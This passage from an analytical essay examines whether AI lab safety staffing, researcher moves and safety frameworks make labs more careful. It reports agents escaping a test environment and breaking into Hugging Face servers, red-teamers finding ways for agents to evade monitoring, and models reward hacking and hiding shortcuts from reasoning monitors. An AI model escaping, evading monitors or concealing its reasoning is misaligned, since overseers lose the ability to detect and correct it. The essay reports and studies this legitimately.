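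Critics replied at length under Karnofsky's post. One said that Anthropic employees had described the policy to them as a binding commitment more than a dozen times. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. If so, the promise helped to recruit some of the safety staff who were there when the company withdrew it. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably partly true, but had seen few specific examples. One commenter was astonished that hardly anyone mentioned money, since Amodei stands to become a billionaire when Anthropic goes public and Karnofsky, who is married to the company's president, will benefit too.

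Williams and Freund at first viewed Anthropic's policy change rather negatively, but came to see it more positively. The old policy had always contained an escape clause in a footnote, and they had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They preferred honesty about that to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would use it as an excuse. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now regard safety commitments from any lab as worthless.

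Anthropic's defenders can point to safeguards that its staff built and that remain in place, such as the filters against weapons misuse, which have run since May 2025. The new risk reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's employees use and explain why the company went ahead with them, which Williams and Freund say no other frontier company does in a structured way. In the same month as the policy change, Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, though there's no evidence that the safety staff were behind that decision.

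None of this satisfied Coxon, who told readers on leaving that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to The Straits Times, Coxon considered Anthropic's efforts genuine but believed that no company can responsibly build an AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Several reviewers for the Future of Life Institute were as harsh, describing both companies as racing towards self-improving AI at the risk of permanently losing control of it. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". The institute's Index still ranks Anthropic first, which is compatible with these criticisms because a company can be safer than its competitors and still be unsafe.

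The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said in the institute's summary that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Meta has perhaps five technical safety staff and Anthropic at least 40, but both weakened or abandoned their pledges.

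### Do labs with more safety staff get better grades?

For the July 2026 Index, seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The staff figures below come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Olson's count and, for the Chinese company Z.ai, its own answer to the institute's survey.

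| Lab | Safety staff | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 technical | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 15 technical, about 200 of all kinds | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 30 technical | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 5 technical | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | "10+" technical | D− (0.88) |
| xAI | 2 or 3 of all kinds | F (0.65) |

Labs with more safety staff tend to get higher grades. For the four labs in the field growth analysis, ranking them by safety staff gives the same order as ranking them by grade, except that OpenAI and DeepMind swap places. If staffing were unrelated to grades, chance would still produce a match at least this close one time in six. The result also depends on who counts as safety staff, since Olson's broader count probably puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic.

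The grades partly measure staffing. Technical safety research is one of the indicators, and reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba slightly higher marks for having dedicated safety teams. On existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI, the top three companies beat the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers, and none of them got more than a D+. A company also does better if it has people to write public reports and answer surveys, and xAI didn't return the survey this time. The institute concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture, which Ray thought a lab could get right.

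Even a perfect measure of carefulness would not show whether a large safety staff caused it, because careful labs also attract careful people. Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because Anthropic seemed more cautious, so its reputation for caution predated him. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI largely over safety, and they then hired safety researchers and wrote safety policies. The company might have earned its C+ even if the later hires had changed nobody's mind.

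Following one lab over time avoids some of this difficulty. In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, xAI reported four technical safety staff and got a D. A year later, after its senior safety staff had left, it got an F. Z.ai reported 20 to 30 people in the December 2025 edition and "10+" in July 2026, and its grade fell from a D to a D−. Both cases fit the idea that staff make a lab more careful. But Z.ai named three teams in the first edition and only one in the second, so it may not have lost anyone. At xAI, leaders who cared little about safety could have caused both the departures and the low grade.

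The leaders whose carefulness is in question largely decide the size of safety teams, and no outside event like the dismissals Waldinger studied has changed it. The Index covers only nine companies and has staff figures for six of them, so only a very large effect would stand out. In July 2026, only Z.ai gave a number when the institute asked companies how many technical safety staff they had. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. If several labs published their safety staff numbers every year, outsiders could at least check whether staffing tends to fall before standards do.

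## What happened when safety researchers moved between labs?

If safety staff make a lab more careful, the lab they leave should become less careful and the lab that hires them more so. This is hard to test because people tend to leave when other things at the lab are changing too. Nearly all the well-documented cases involve OpenAI, which lost many safety-minded leaders around the end of 2020, more in 2024 and several again in 2026.

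### The split that founded Anthropic

At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. OpenAI's main alignment team had seven members at the time. According to a 2022 forum post, four of them were still at OpenAI and none had joined Anthropic, so the split does not appear to have been a walkout by alignment researchers.

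Two people replied that the count was accurate but misleading. One of them said that many people in other roles at OpenAI, including engineering, cared about safety. Many of them disagreed strongly with the company's leaders, mostly over safety. Amodei had led much of the work on making models more capable and also disliked how the company was run. After Amodei left, others became much less hopeful about doing safety research there. Some followed Amodei to Anthropic, while others went to Redwood Research or started something of their own. This commenter had also heard that Anthropic got two of OpenAI's four best engineers, but didn't know the details.

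The other reply listed thirteen people who had gone to Anthropic. Daniela Amodei had overseen OpenAI's safety and policy teams, Chris Olah had run interpretability, Jack Clark had directed policy, and Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3. Paul Christiano, who led the alignment team, had also left to found the Alignment Research Center. The commenter warned readers not to rely too heavily on the list, because he or she had compiled it partly from LinkedIn and had not really tried to cover new hires.

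OpenAI therefore kept most of its alignment team but lost many of the senior people who supported it. That may have been the greater loss, if leaders decide how much a safety team can do. But OpenAI also rebuilt, hiring Jan Leike from DeepMind to run the alignment team and adding Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo to its policy staff. Two and a half years after the split, it set up the Superalignment team and promised it computing power. OpenAI didn't keep that promise. Perhaps it would have if Amodei and the others had stayed, though nobody can check. But a company that had stopped caring about safety in 2021 would have had little reason to make the promise.

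The split also created another frontier lab, which the earlier calculation didn't account for. When researchers start a new lab, someone has to repeat all the implementation work on its models, and the lab might itself build the dangerous system. Anthropic is now the main example of concentration, but in 2021 its founders were spreading safety-minded people more widely. Whether this reduced risk depends mostly on whether Anthropic has made its competitors more careful or just given them another company to race against.

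### Leike takes his research to Anthropic

Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, as Superalignment ended, complaining that safety there had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic that same month. Lazzaro reported that Leike planned to "continue the superalignment mission" there with a new team. The team would work on scalable oversight, using AI to do alignment research, and weak-to-strong generalization, which means getting good behaviour out of a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it.

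So the research continued under another employer. The world may have lost very little exportable research, since OpenAI could still read whatever Leike's new team published. But OpenAI did lose people who had been working on its own models.

The diminishing-returns curve used earlier gives a rough estimate of how such a move affects risk. Suppose one researcher leaves a team of 15 at OpenAI for a team of 40 at Anthropic, the sizes in the 2025 field growth analysis. The share of risk removed falls by 1.7 percentage points at OpenAI and rises by 0.55 points at Anthropic. If the two labs are equally likely to build the dangerous system, the researcher would have to reduce risk at Anthropic by about three times as much as the curve predicts to offset the loss at OpenAI. On the curve with a critical mass of 60, the move is already a net gain, because OpenAI loses only 0.09 points and Anthropic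 gains 1.4.

Superalignment was an unusual case. If the reports about its computing power are right, its researchers had a tenth or less of the chips they expected. Someone who can't run experiments at one lab might easily do three times as much at a lab that lets them, but a gain that large would be implausible for someone who already had what they needed.

More people left OpenAI that year. John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over alignment work, went to Anthropic in August. Miles Brundage, who advised on OpenAI's readiness for very advanced AI, left in October, and Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, left in November. Kokotajlo, who had already left, had called the race to build very advanced AI "reckless". OpenAI replied in Fortune (2024) that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial.

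Schulman left Anthropic in February 2025, about six months after arriving, for Thinking Machines Lab, a startup run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Weng went there too, while Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. The researchers OpenAI lost in 2024 ended up spread over at least three companies, two of them new.

### A move each way in early 2026

Andrea Vallone spent three years at OpenAI and founded its model policy research team. In the last year, Vallone led research on how a chatbot should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental illness. The work was urgent because some users had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and several families were suing. In January 2026, Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team, reporting to Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

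Much of Vallone's work at OpenAI was probably implementation, because a good policy for distressed users helps only once somebody has trained a model to follow it. ChatGPT has the most users, so anybody working on that problem can help more people at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Vallone's new team worked on the risks of AI models more broadly, and it is less obvious at which lab that work would help more people.

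It isn't clear why Vallone left. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* cites Financial Times sources who said OpenAI had moved resources from exploratory research to improving ChatGPT. It lists Vallone among those who left around then and links several of the departures to disagreements over resources. That explanation seems to fit someone doing long-term research better than it fits Vallone, who studied how ChatGPT responds to people.

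OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, the person in charge of getting ready for severe risks from its models. It had advertised the job in December 2025 with base pay of up to $555,000 a year, and Sam Altman announced the hire on 3 February 2026. Tang (2026) notes in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* that Scandinaro had previously been on an AI safety team at Anthropic.

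Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" and planned to work with the new hire on company-wide changes. In announcing the move, Scandinaro warned of "risks of extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and said there wasn't much time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

In principle, this move is close to what advocates of dispersal want. Anthropic has many people who can do safety work, so it could spare one more easily than most labs could. OpenAI offered a job with some authority in a company that others were leaving. The move also shows that a lab can attract people from a rival with a better reputation for safety if the role is senior enough and the pay is high. There is little public evidence of what Scandinaro changed, and within six months OpenAI had rearranged much of the organisation surrounding the job.

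### Eight to one

Reporters mostly write about senior people, so the moves they name are a small and unrepresentative sample. In 2025, the investment firm SignalFire looked at the technology workforce more broadly. It found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI, according to Nolan (2025), *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one.

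These figures cover engineers in general, so they can't show where safety researchers went. Anthropic's models were popular with programmers, which could attract an engineer who had no views about AI risk. The company was also growing fast, and rivals employ many of the people a growing lab wants to hire.

If the ratios compare numbers of people, they also depend on the size of each company. Suppose one lab has 3,000 engineers and another has 1,000, and 2 percent of each move to the other. Sixty engineers leave the larger lab and 20 leave the smaller one, a ratio of three to one, even though engineers at both labs are equally likely to switch. Size alone probably doesn't explain a ratio as large as eight to one.

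SignalFire's retention figures look much less dramatic. Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the people it hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78 percent, OpenAI 67 percent and Meta 64 percent. DeepMind therefore kept its recent hires nearly as well as Anthropic did, despite the eleven-to-one ratio of moves in Anthropic's favor. Both can be true if few people moved between the two labs, since eleven people going one way and one coming back gives the same ratio as 110 and 10. The ratios also exclude people who leave for somewhere other than a lab, such as Joe Benton, who moved to the outside evaluator METR.

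DeepMind also makes it expensive to leave. According to Nolan, it reportedly holds some AI researchers to non-compete clauses, which stop them from joining a rival for six to twelve months. They stay on their normal salary in the meantime but have no work to do. (California generally doesn't enforce such clauses, so they probably matter more in London, where DeepMind has its headquarters.)

A year out under a non-compete might be pleasant for the researcher, but it is bad for the research. Somebody who sits out six months and is then 10 percent more productive at the new lab needs five years to make up the lost work, or ten years if they sit out a full year. Few people in AI can plan that far ahead, and what they knew about the old lab's models will be out of date long before then. With non-competes like these, it is better to choose the right lab at the start of a career than to move later,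 unless moving makes an enormous difference to what the researcher can do.

### OpenAI reorganises its safety teams

Some people at OpenAI left safety jobs in 2026 without leaving the company. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that OpenAI had closed the team in February and moved its seven members to other teams. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team since its creation in September 2024, became "chief futurist".

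The closure of Mission Alignment was probably less serious than Gizmodo made it sound when it later described the team as seemingly the successor to Superalignment. Mission Alignment had fewer than a third as many people as Superalignment, and Platformer says that OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also described the team's purpose as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". That description is too broad to show what work the team did. OpenAI confirmed that the team's members had new roles, and whether the company lost any safety work depends on what those roles were.

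The July reorganisation was larger. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Zeff, who broke the story for Wired, saw Chen's memo. In it, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, so it now had "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever. Chen also said the change would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

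Putting a safety team under a research leader might help. A team that sees a model only near the end of training can do little except object to its release, while one that works with the people training it can fix problems earlier. The danger is that safety staff then answer to someone whose main job is to get models finished. Glaese was already OpenAI's head of alignment as well as a vice-president of research, so OpenAI wasn't handing safety to an outsider. But Stan points out that OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years, which suggests that the first attempt hadn't solved the problem.

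Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and replaced Weng in 2024. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head, the third person in that position in under two years. Achiam resigned the same week, after nine years of safety research at the company. Gizmodo joked about the turnover in OpenAI's safety leadership but conceded that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI had forced Heidecke out to speed up its releases.

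OpenAI was also losing other executives. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy, who had been on medical leave. One of its sources described the exits as an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders before the company went public. A dispute over safety is therefore only one possible explanation for the head of safety leaving that same summer. Still, Achiam, Heidecke, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and the former safety team leader Sandhini Agarwal had all gone by mid-August, which is a lot of departures from a small part of the company, even during a general turnover.

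### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

In July OpenAI also revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Financial Times dated the disputed closure of the preparedness team to the end of July, which would be only weeks later. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

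A day after publishing an article about the Financial Times report, Constantin added OpenAI's denial and admitted that OpenAI should have had a chance to comment first. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

The headlines understated how much the two accounts agree. Both say that senior people in separate areas are responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI added that these leaders all report to Jain, as does the leader responsible for AI that improves itself. Nobody seems to have lost a job over the change. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether several specialists under one manager still count as a team. Constantin complained that no single team now considers all the risks together. This matters if a model could combine dangers, for example by using its hacking skills to get out of a test. Jain could in principle consider the risks together, but also runs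 the rest of safety.

Scandinaro's position is less clear. In July, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness, but the August statement that Constantin quotes mentions only Jain and the specialists. At the least, this is a warning to anyone who leaves a large safety team for an important job at another lab that the new lab can change the job after they arrive.

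### Christiano returns, and three researchers lose their jobs

Christiano, who left OpenAI's alignment team in 2021, returned on 9 September 2026 as a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Christiano also joined its safety and security committee. The committee has the final say on releasing new models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026).

Christiano's reasons for joining the board were unusually blunt. Christiano wrote that there was a substantial risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, that this might happen very soon, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Christiano joined because OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it rose to the challenge.

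Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) called the appointment a very political signal, coming just as OpenAI faced new criticism of its safety procedures. A company under attack benefits from having a famous critic on its board. But if the committee really can block a release, a seat on it may be worth more than dozens of research posts. Whoever makes that decision is an O-ring in the sense used earlier. Outsiders have little evidence of whether the committee uses its power. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, hadn't commented publicly on the recent escapes by the time Christiano joined, and the committee had let OpenAI release its Astra model the week before.

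A month later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

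The researchers give a different account. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter the three posted, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

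There's no good way to decide between these accounts without the messages. A researcher can sincerely but wrongly believe that a document is safe to share, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who annoy it. According to the letter, the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals also made people less willing to disagree openly about safety, which could happen whichever side is right. Staff who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong will probably tell outsiders less than they're allowed to.

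This matters for dispersal because two of the three were doing work that connects labs with each other or with outside evaluators. A small team gains a lot from such contacts because it can't do everything itself. If people can lose their jobs over these contacts, researchers at different labs will behave more like separate small teams than like one field.

### The same months brought pauses and more monitoring

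Despite the departures of safety researchers, OpenAI adopted some of the strongest precautions it had ever announced in 2026. In August it told Axios that it would pause some reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. It then stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

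OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes what changed afterwards. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has begun writing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a particular use of a model is safe enough. A model also needs one review before staff can use it and another before the public can.

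OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. It let two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that watches its internal agents. METR's October 2026 report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, says they found several ways for an agent to evade the system, and that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. By the end of the month, OpenAI was monitoring all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

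These measures are expensive, and stopping the most capable models for twelve days must have hurt a company competing with Anthropic and Google. A lab that had given up on safety would be unlikely to take them. But OpenAI took most of them after something had gone wrong, and a more careful company might have cut off internet access before a model found a way to use it. It seems the people who remained could still get large changes made, at least when an embarrassing incident had just shown why they were necessary.

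Olson counted about 200 safety staff still at OpenAI in March 2026, after the exits of 2024 and the closure of Mission Alignment. If four leaders and three researchers left, nearly all of the staff would remain. But OpenAI would lose a good deal of experience, and the new leaders would need time to earn the standing that the old ones had.

### Did people leave because OpenAI had changed?

People who leave a lab over safety usually do so because they think it has already become less careful. OpenAI's Superalignment team was reportedly short of chips well before Leike resigned. If Leike had stayed, the team might have survived, but it would probably still have been short of chips. Leike's resignation is therefore better evidence that OpenAI was already neglecting the team than that the resignation caused OpenAI to neglect safety.

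Ilya Sutskever's case is a bit more useful because the chip shortage didn't cause his absence but reportedly got worse after it. Of these cases, his is about the closest to the sudden deaths of scientists that Azoulay and colleagues studied. But the crisis that led to his absence also strengthened Altman and removed most of the directors who had opposed him, and either change could have hurt the team too.

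Too much changed at OpenAI in 2026 to isolate the effect of safety staff leaving. The company was preparing to sell shares, releasing models faster, replacing its commercial leaders and dealing with agents that had broken out of their tests. Any of these could have led safety staff to leave, and any could also have changed how careful the company was. Even a good measure of carefulness would be hard to interpret. Wider monitoring catches more bad behaviour, so the number of known incidents might rise even as a lab's models got safer. The Future of Life Institute's July grades don't help, because they rest on evidence from before most of these changes.

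Evidence from the lab that gained people is also inconclusive. Anthropic attracted Leike, Vallone and many others, yet it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, the month after reports of Vallone's arrival. That isn't a reason to blame the new arrivals. Their research and the safeguards they helped to build may have been excellent, and Anthropic might have weakened its policy sooner without them. But the decision counts against a simple version of the theory, in which each safety researcher who joins a lab makes its leaders a little more cautious.

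Resignations may do a lab little harm, but they give outsiders useful information. Leaving a frontier lab can mean giving up colleagues, computing power and a great deal of money, so it is worth listening when someone leaves and says the company isn't safe. Those who stay have often seen the same things and reached a different conclusion, but they have more reason to keep quiet about their doubts. A string of resignations should lower an outsider's opinion of a lab somewhat.

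Information about safety researchers' moves between labs comes almost entirely from OpenAI, whose former staff and leaked memos get a lot of attention. According to SignalFire, DeepMind had lost 22 percent of the people it hired over two years. Some of them may have been safety researchers with equally serious complaints who were waiting out a non-compete on full pay.

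## Do safety practices spread with people or by other routes?

A researcher who moves to another lab may introduce safety practices that are new to it. If practices mostly spread this way, a lab that hires no alignment researchers will go without them, which is a strong argument for dispersal. But if a lab can get the same practices from a paper or a free tool, or adopts them to meet a government deadline, it matters much less where the researchers who developed them work.

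### What a paper leaves out

A paper about a safety method describes the version that worked. It usually leaves out the versions that failed, and it can't cover every odd result that turns out to be a bug. People who have used the method for a year know a lot of this without having written it down, and economists call this tacit knowledge.

Newcomers also bring contacts, so when they get stuck they can ask former colleagues for help, within the limits of what both employers allow. Someone also has to argue for a safety method while a training run is being planned in a hurry, and a person in the meeting who has seen the method work is harder to ignore than a paper.

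### What engineers take with them

Most research on this question is about the semiconductor industry and uses patents. A patent names its inventors and their employer and cites the earlier patents it builds on, so economists can see when an inventor changes employers and whether the new employer starts using the old one's ideas.

Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut found in 1999 that knowledge about semiconductors stayed local only in certain regions, where engineers often moved between nearby firms but rarely left the area. This suggests that engineers carried much of that knowledge with them.

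In *Learning-by-Hiring*, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) followed the patents of engineers who left American firms for foreign ones, to see when hired engineers bring knowledge with them. Knowledge was more likely to move with them if the new employer was less set in its technical habits, if the engineer's expertise was far from the firm's own, and if the engineer worked outside the firm's core business.

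In *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, the same economists studied 28 engineers who moved to Korea or Taiwan. The engineers filed 72 patents before moving and 82 afterwards, and the later patents built on the work of their former American employers. Korea received no American semiconductor patents in 1983 and 386 in 1997. A few dozen engineers can't account for all of that growth, but interviews in both countries suggested that such engineers played a significant part.

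An alignment researcher who joins a lab with almost no safety staff fits this pattern well. The expertise is unfamiliar there, the work is outside the core business, and a young company may have few fixed habits. On this evidence, the researcher should bring more new knowledge to xAI than to Anthropic, where colleagues already know most of it. But Song and colleagues also point out that a firm needs some related knowledge to absorb what a newcomer brings. The Korean firms also badly wanted to make better chips, whereas a careless lab may not want a safety researcher's knowledge.

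### How much stays with the recruit?

Studies like these can exaggerate the effect of hiring, because a firm may recruit an inventor whose work it would have used anyway. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, found that firms were already citing their future recruits' patents unusually often before the move. To correct for this, they compared the rise in those citations after the move with the rise for similar patents by other inventors.

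Hiring still roughly tripled the firm's use of a recruit's earlier inventions (an increase of about 202 percent), but from a very low base. On average, the firm went from citing each patent once every 71 years to once every 25.

Patents are public, so the firm's engineers could have read them all along. This suggests that publishing safety research may not be enough to get other labs to use it.

Almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own earlier work. Inventors at the firm who hadn't collaborated with the recruit accounted for only about a third. Singh and Agrawal expected the recruit's share to shrink as colleagues learned, but it stayed high for years. A lab that hires one safety expert may therefore benefit from the expert's own work without their colleagues learning much. When three senior safety people left xAI at about the same time, the company probably lost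 much of what they knew.

A firm that loses an employee can also learn from the firm that hires them. In *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot*, Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010) studied 154 semiconductor firms and about 42,000 patents. After an engineer left, the old employer became more likely to cite the new employer's patents. They suggest this happens because former colleagues keep talking and because people pay more attention to a company once a friend works there.

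The effect was weaker when the two firms were close together, presumably because their engineers had other ways to learn about each other's work. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many safety researchers already know each other, so a move between them may create few new connections. A move to a Chinese lab would probably create many more, but few Western researchers are likely to move to one.

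### Safety frameworks and government deadlines

Anthropic published its first safety framework on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic counts this as a success for its own policy, writing that both companies adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". (Google DeepMind took eight.)

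Karnofsky and METR came up with the idea of responsible scaling policies before he joined Anthropic, and they pitched it, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's rivals seem to have copied Anthropic, but if several labs heard the pitch, Anthropic may simply have been the quickest to act.

Governments also pressed AI companies to publish their safety practices. In September 2023 Britain's technology secretary asked Google DeepMind to describe its approach to seven areas of safety before a summit that autumn, and the company published its answers in *AI Safety Summit* (2023). At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Google DeepMind had released its framework a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta published one in February 2025, and xAI published a draft the same month.

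Meta and xAI are the most informative cases because they had very few safety staff. A public promise with a deadline was apparently enough to make each of them publish a document. There is no sign that a recruit from Anthropic brought the idea to any of these labs. Aleksander Mądry, who led OpenAI's preparedness team, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. More safety staff were moving from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. OpenAI may therefore have been watching its former employees, as Corredoira and Rosenkopf would predict, but nobody has shown that it was.

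Labs also adapted the idea to their own needs. Google built its version around "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds for dangerous abilities, and presented it as an addition to its existing safety practices.

Publishing a safety framework is much easier than following it. In spring 2025, Google released its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model. Kahn and Nolan report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome". The campaign group PauseAI argued in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that the release had broken Google's Seoul promises. Google DeepMind had one of the largest safety teams in the industry, so a shortage of knowledgeable staff probably wasn't the problem.

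Google's reporting has since become more detailed. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on how people might misuse the model, testing by outside groups and whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests. Outside criticism may have helped, as may recent laws in California, New York and the European Union that require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

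In 2023, Karnofsky hoped that governments would require safety practices companies had already adopted, because in his experience that is much easier than requiring something nobody has tried. So far, laws have mostly led more companies to produce safety documents. He doesn't think any government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain conditions.

### Don't punish the model for what it writes

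Labs have also developed a norm against penalising a model during training whenever its reasoning looks bad, a practice that many safety researchers now consider a serious mistake. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can read it for signs of cheating.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed why in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. A model they were training on programming tasks learned to cheat, for example by ending a program before all the tests had run. It often wrote about this in its reasoning, so a weaker model that read the reasoning could catch it. When the researchers penalised the model for the thoughts that the weaker one flagged, it kept cheating but largely stopped writing about it.

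In July 2025 about 40 researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper that drew on this work. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several organisations outside the labs. They asked developers to measure how well others can monitor their models' reasoning, and to consider this when deciding how to train and release the models.

This norm didn't need anybody to change jobs. OpenAI published the experiment, and researchers at rival labs put their names to the advice. Waldinger and Azoulay both found that scientists depend more on their co-authors than on other people in the same building. Here some of the co-authors already worked at the labs that would have to follow the advice. (The two lead authors, Korbak and Balesni, worked outside the labs at the time and only later joined OpenAI.)

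It also helped that the norm was cheap, since leaving out a penalty takes no extra chips and customers don't notice the difference.

But Google broke the norm by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. After the mistake, somebody relying on the model's reasoning would have missed more than a third of its shortcuts.

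A team that didn't know about OpenAI's experiment could easily have taken the 61 percent fall for good news. Anca Dragan did know about it, because she co-wrote the joint paper. So Google had people who understood the norm well, and it still made the mistake. They were able to recognise the problem and publish the numbers, which other labs can now learn from. A lab with two or three overworked safety staff might make the same mistake and never find out. Outsiders probably wouldn't find out either, because they can't see how a lab rewards its models in training.

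### Testing each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests each had run on the other's models. Each lab gave the other access to models it had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed.

Each lab reported some results that favoured the other's models. Anthropic's researchers found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models on most of their tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions on one factual test, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and got more wrong.

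A lab's own researchers choose which failures to look for, so a rival with different tests may catch something they missed. Nobody has to change employers for this, but each lab needs people who can design tests, run them and explain the results to colleagues. The labs also have to trust each other enough to allow the testing. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude in a dispute over how OpenAI's staff were using it, though it said it would still allow access for safety testing.

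In October 2025 Anthropic released a free testing tool called Petri, which needs less cooperation. A researcher describes a situation in a sentence or two, such as an AI employee discovering that its company is hiding a chemical leak. One AI plays the users and simulates the company's email and files while the model under test tries to do its job. Another AI scores the conversation for deception, flattery and other bad behaviour. Anthropic tested 14 models with Petri, using 111 such descriptions.

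A lab can start using a tool like this without hiring anyone from Anthropic. Outsiders can also run it on any model they have access to, so a careless lab can't avoid the results just by declining to test. The lab still needs its own staff to work out why the model misbehaved and to retrain it.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders hoped that their safety practices would set off a "race to the top", in which labs compete to be more responsible. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Karnofsky described how this might work. A lab at the frontier can develop a safety measure, make it cheap and show that it doesn't hurt the business. Rivals then have less excuse not to adopt it. A lab with a good reputation may also find it easier to hire, which gives its competitors another reason to improve.

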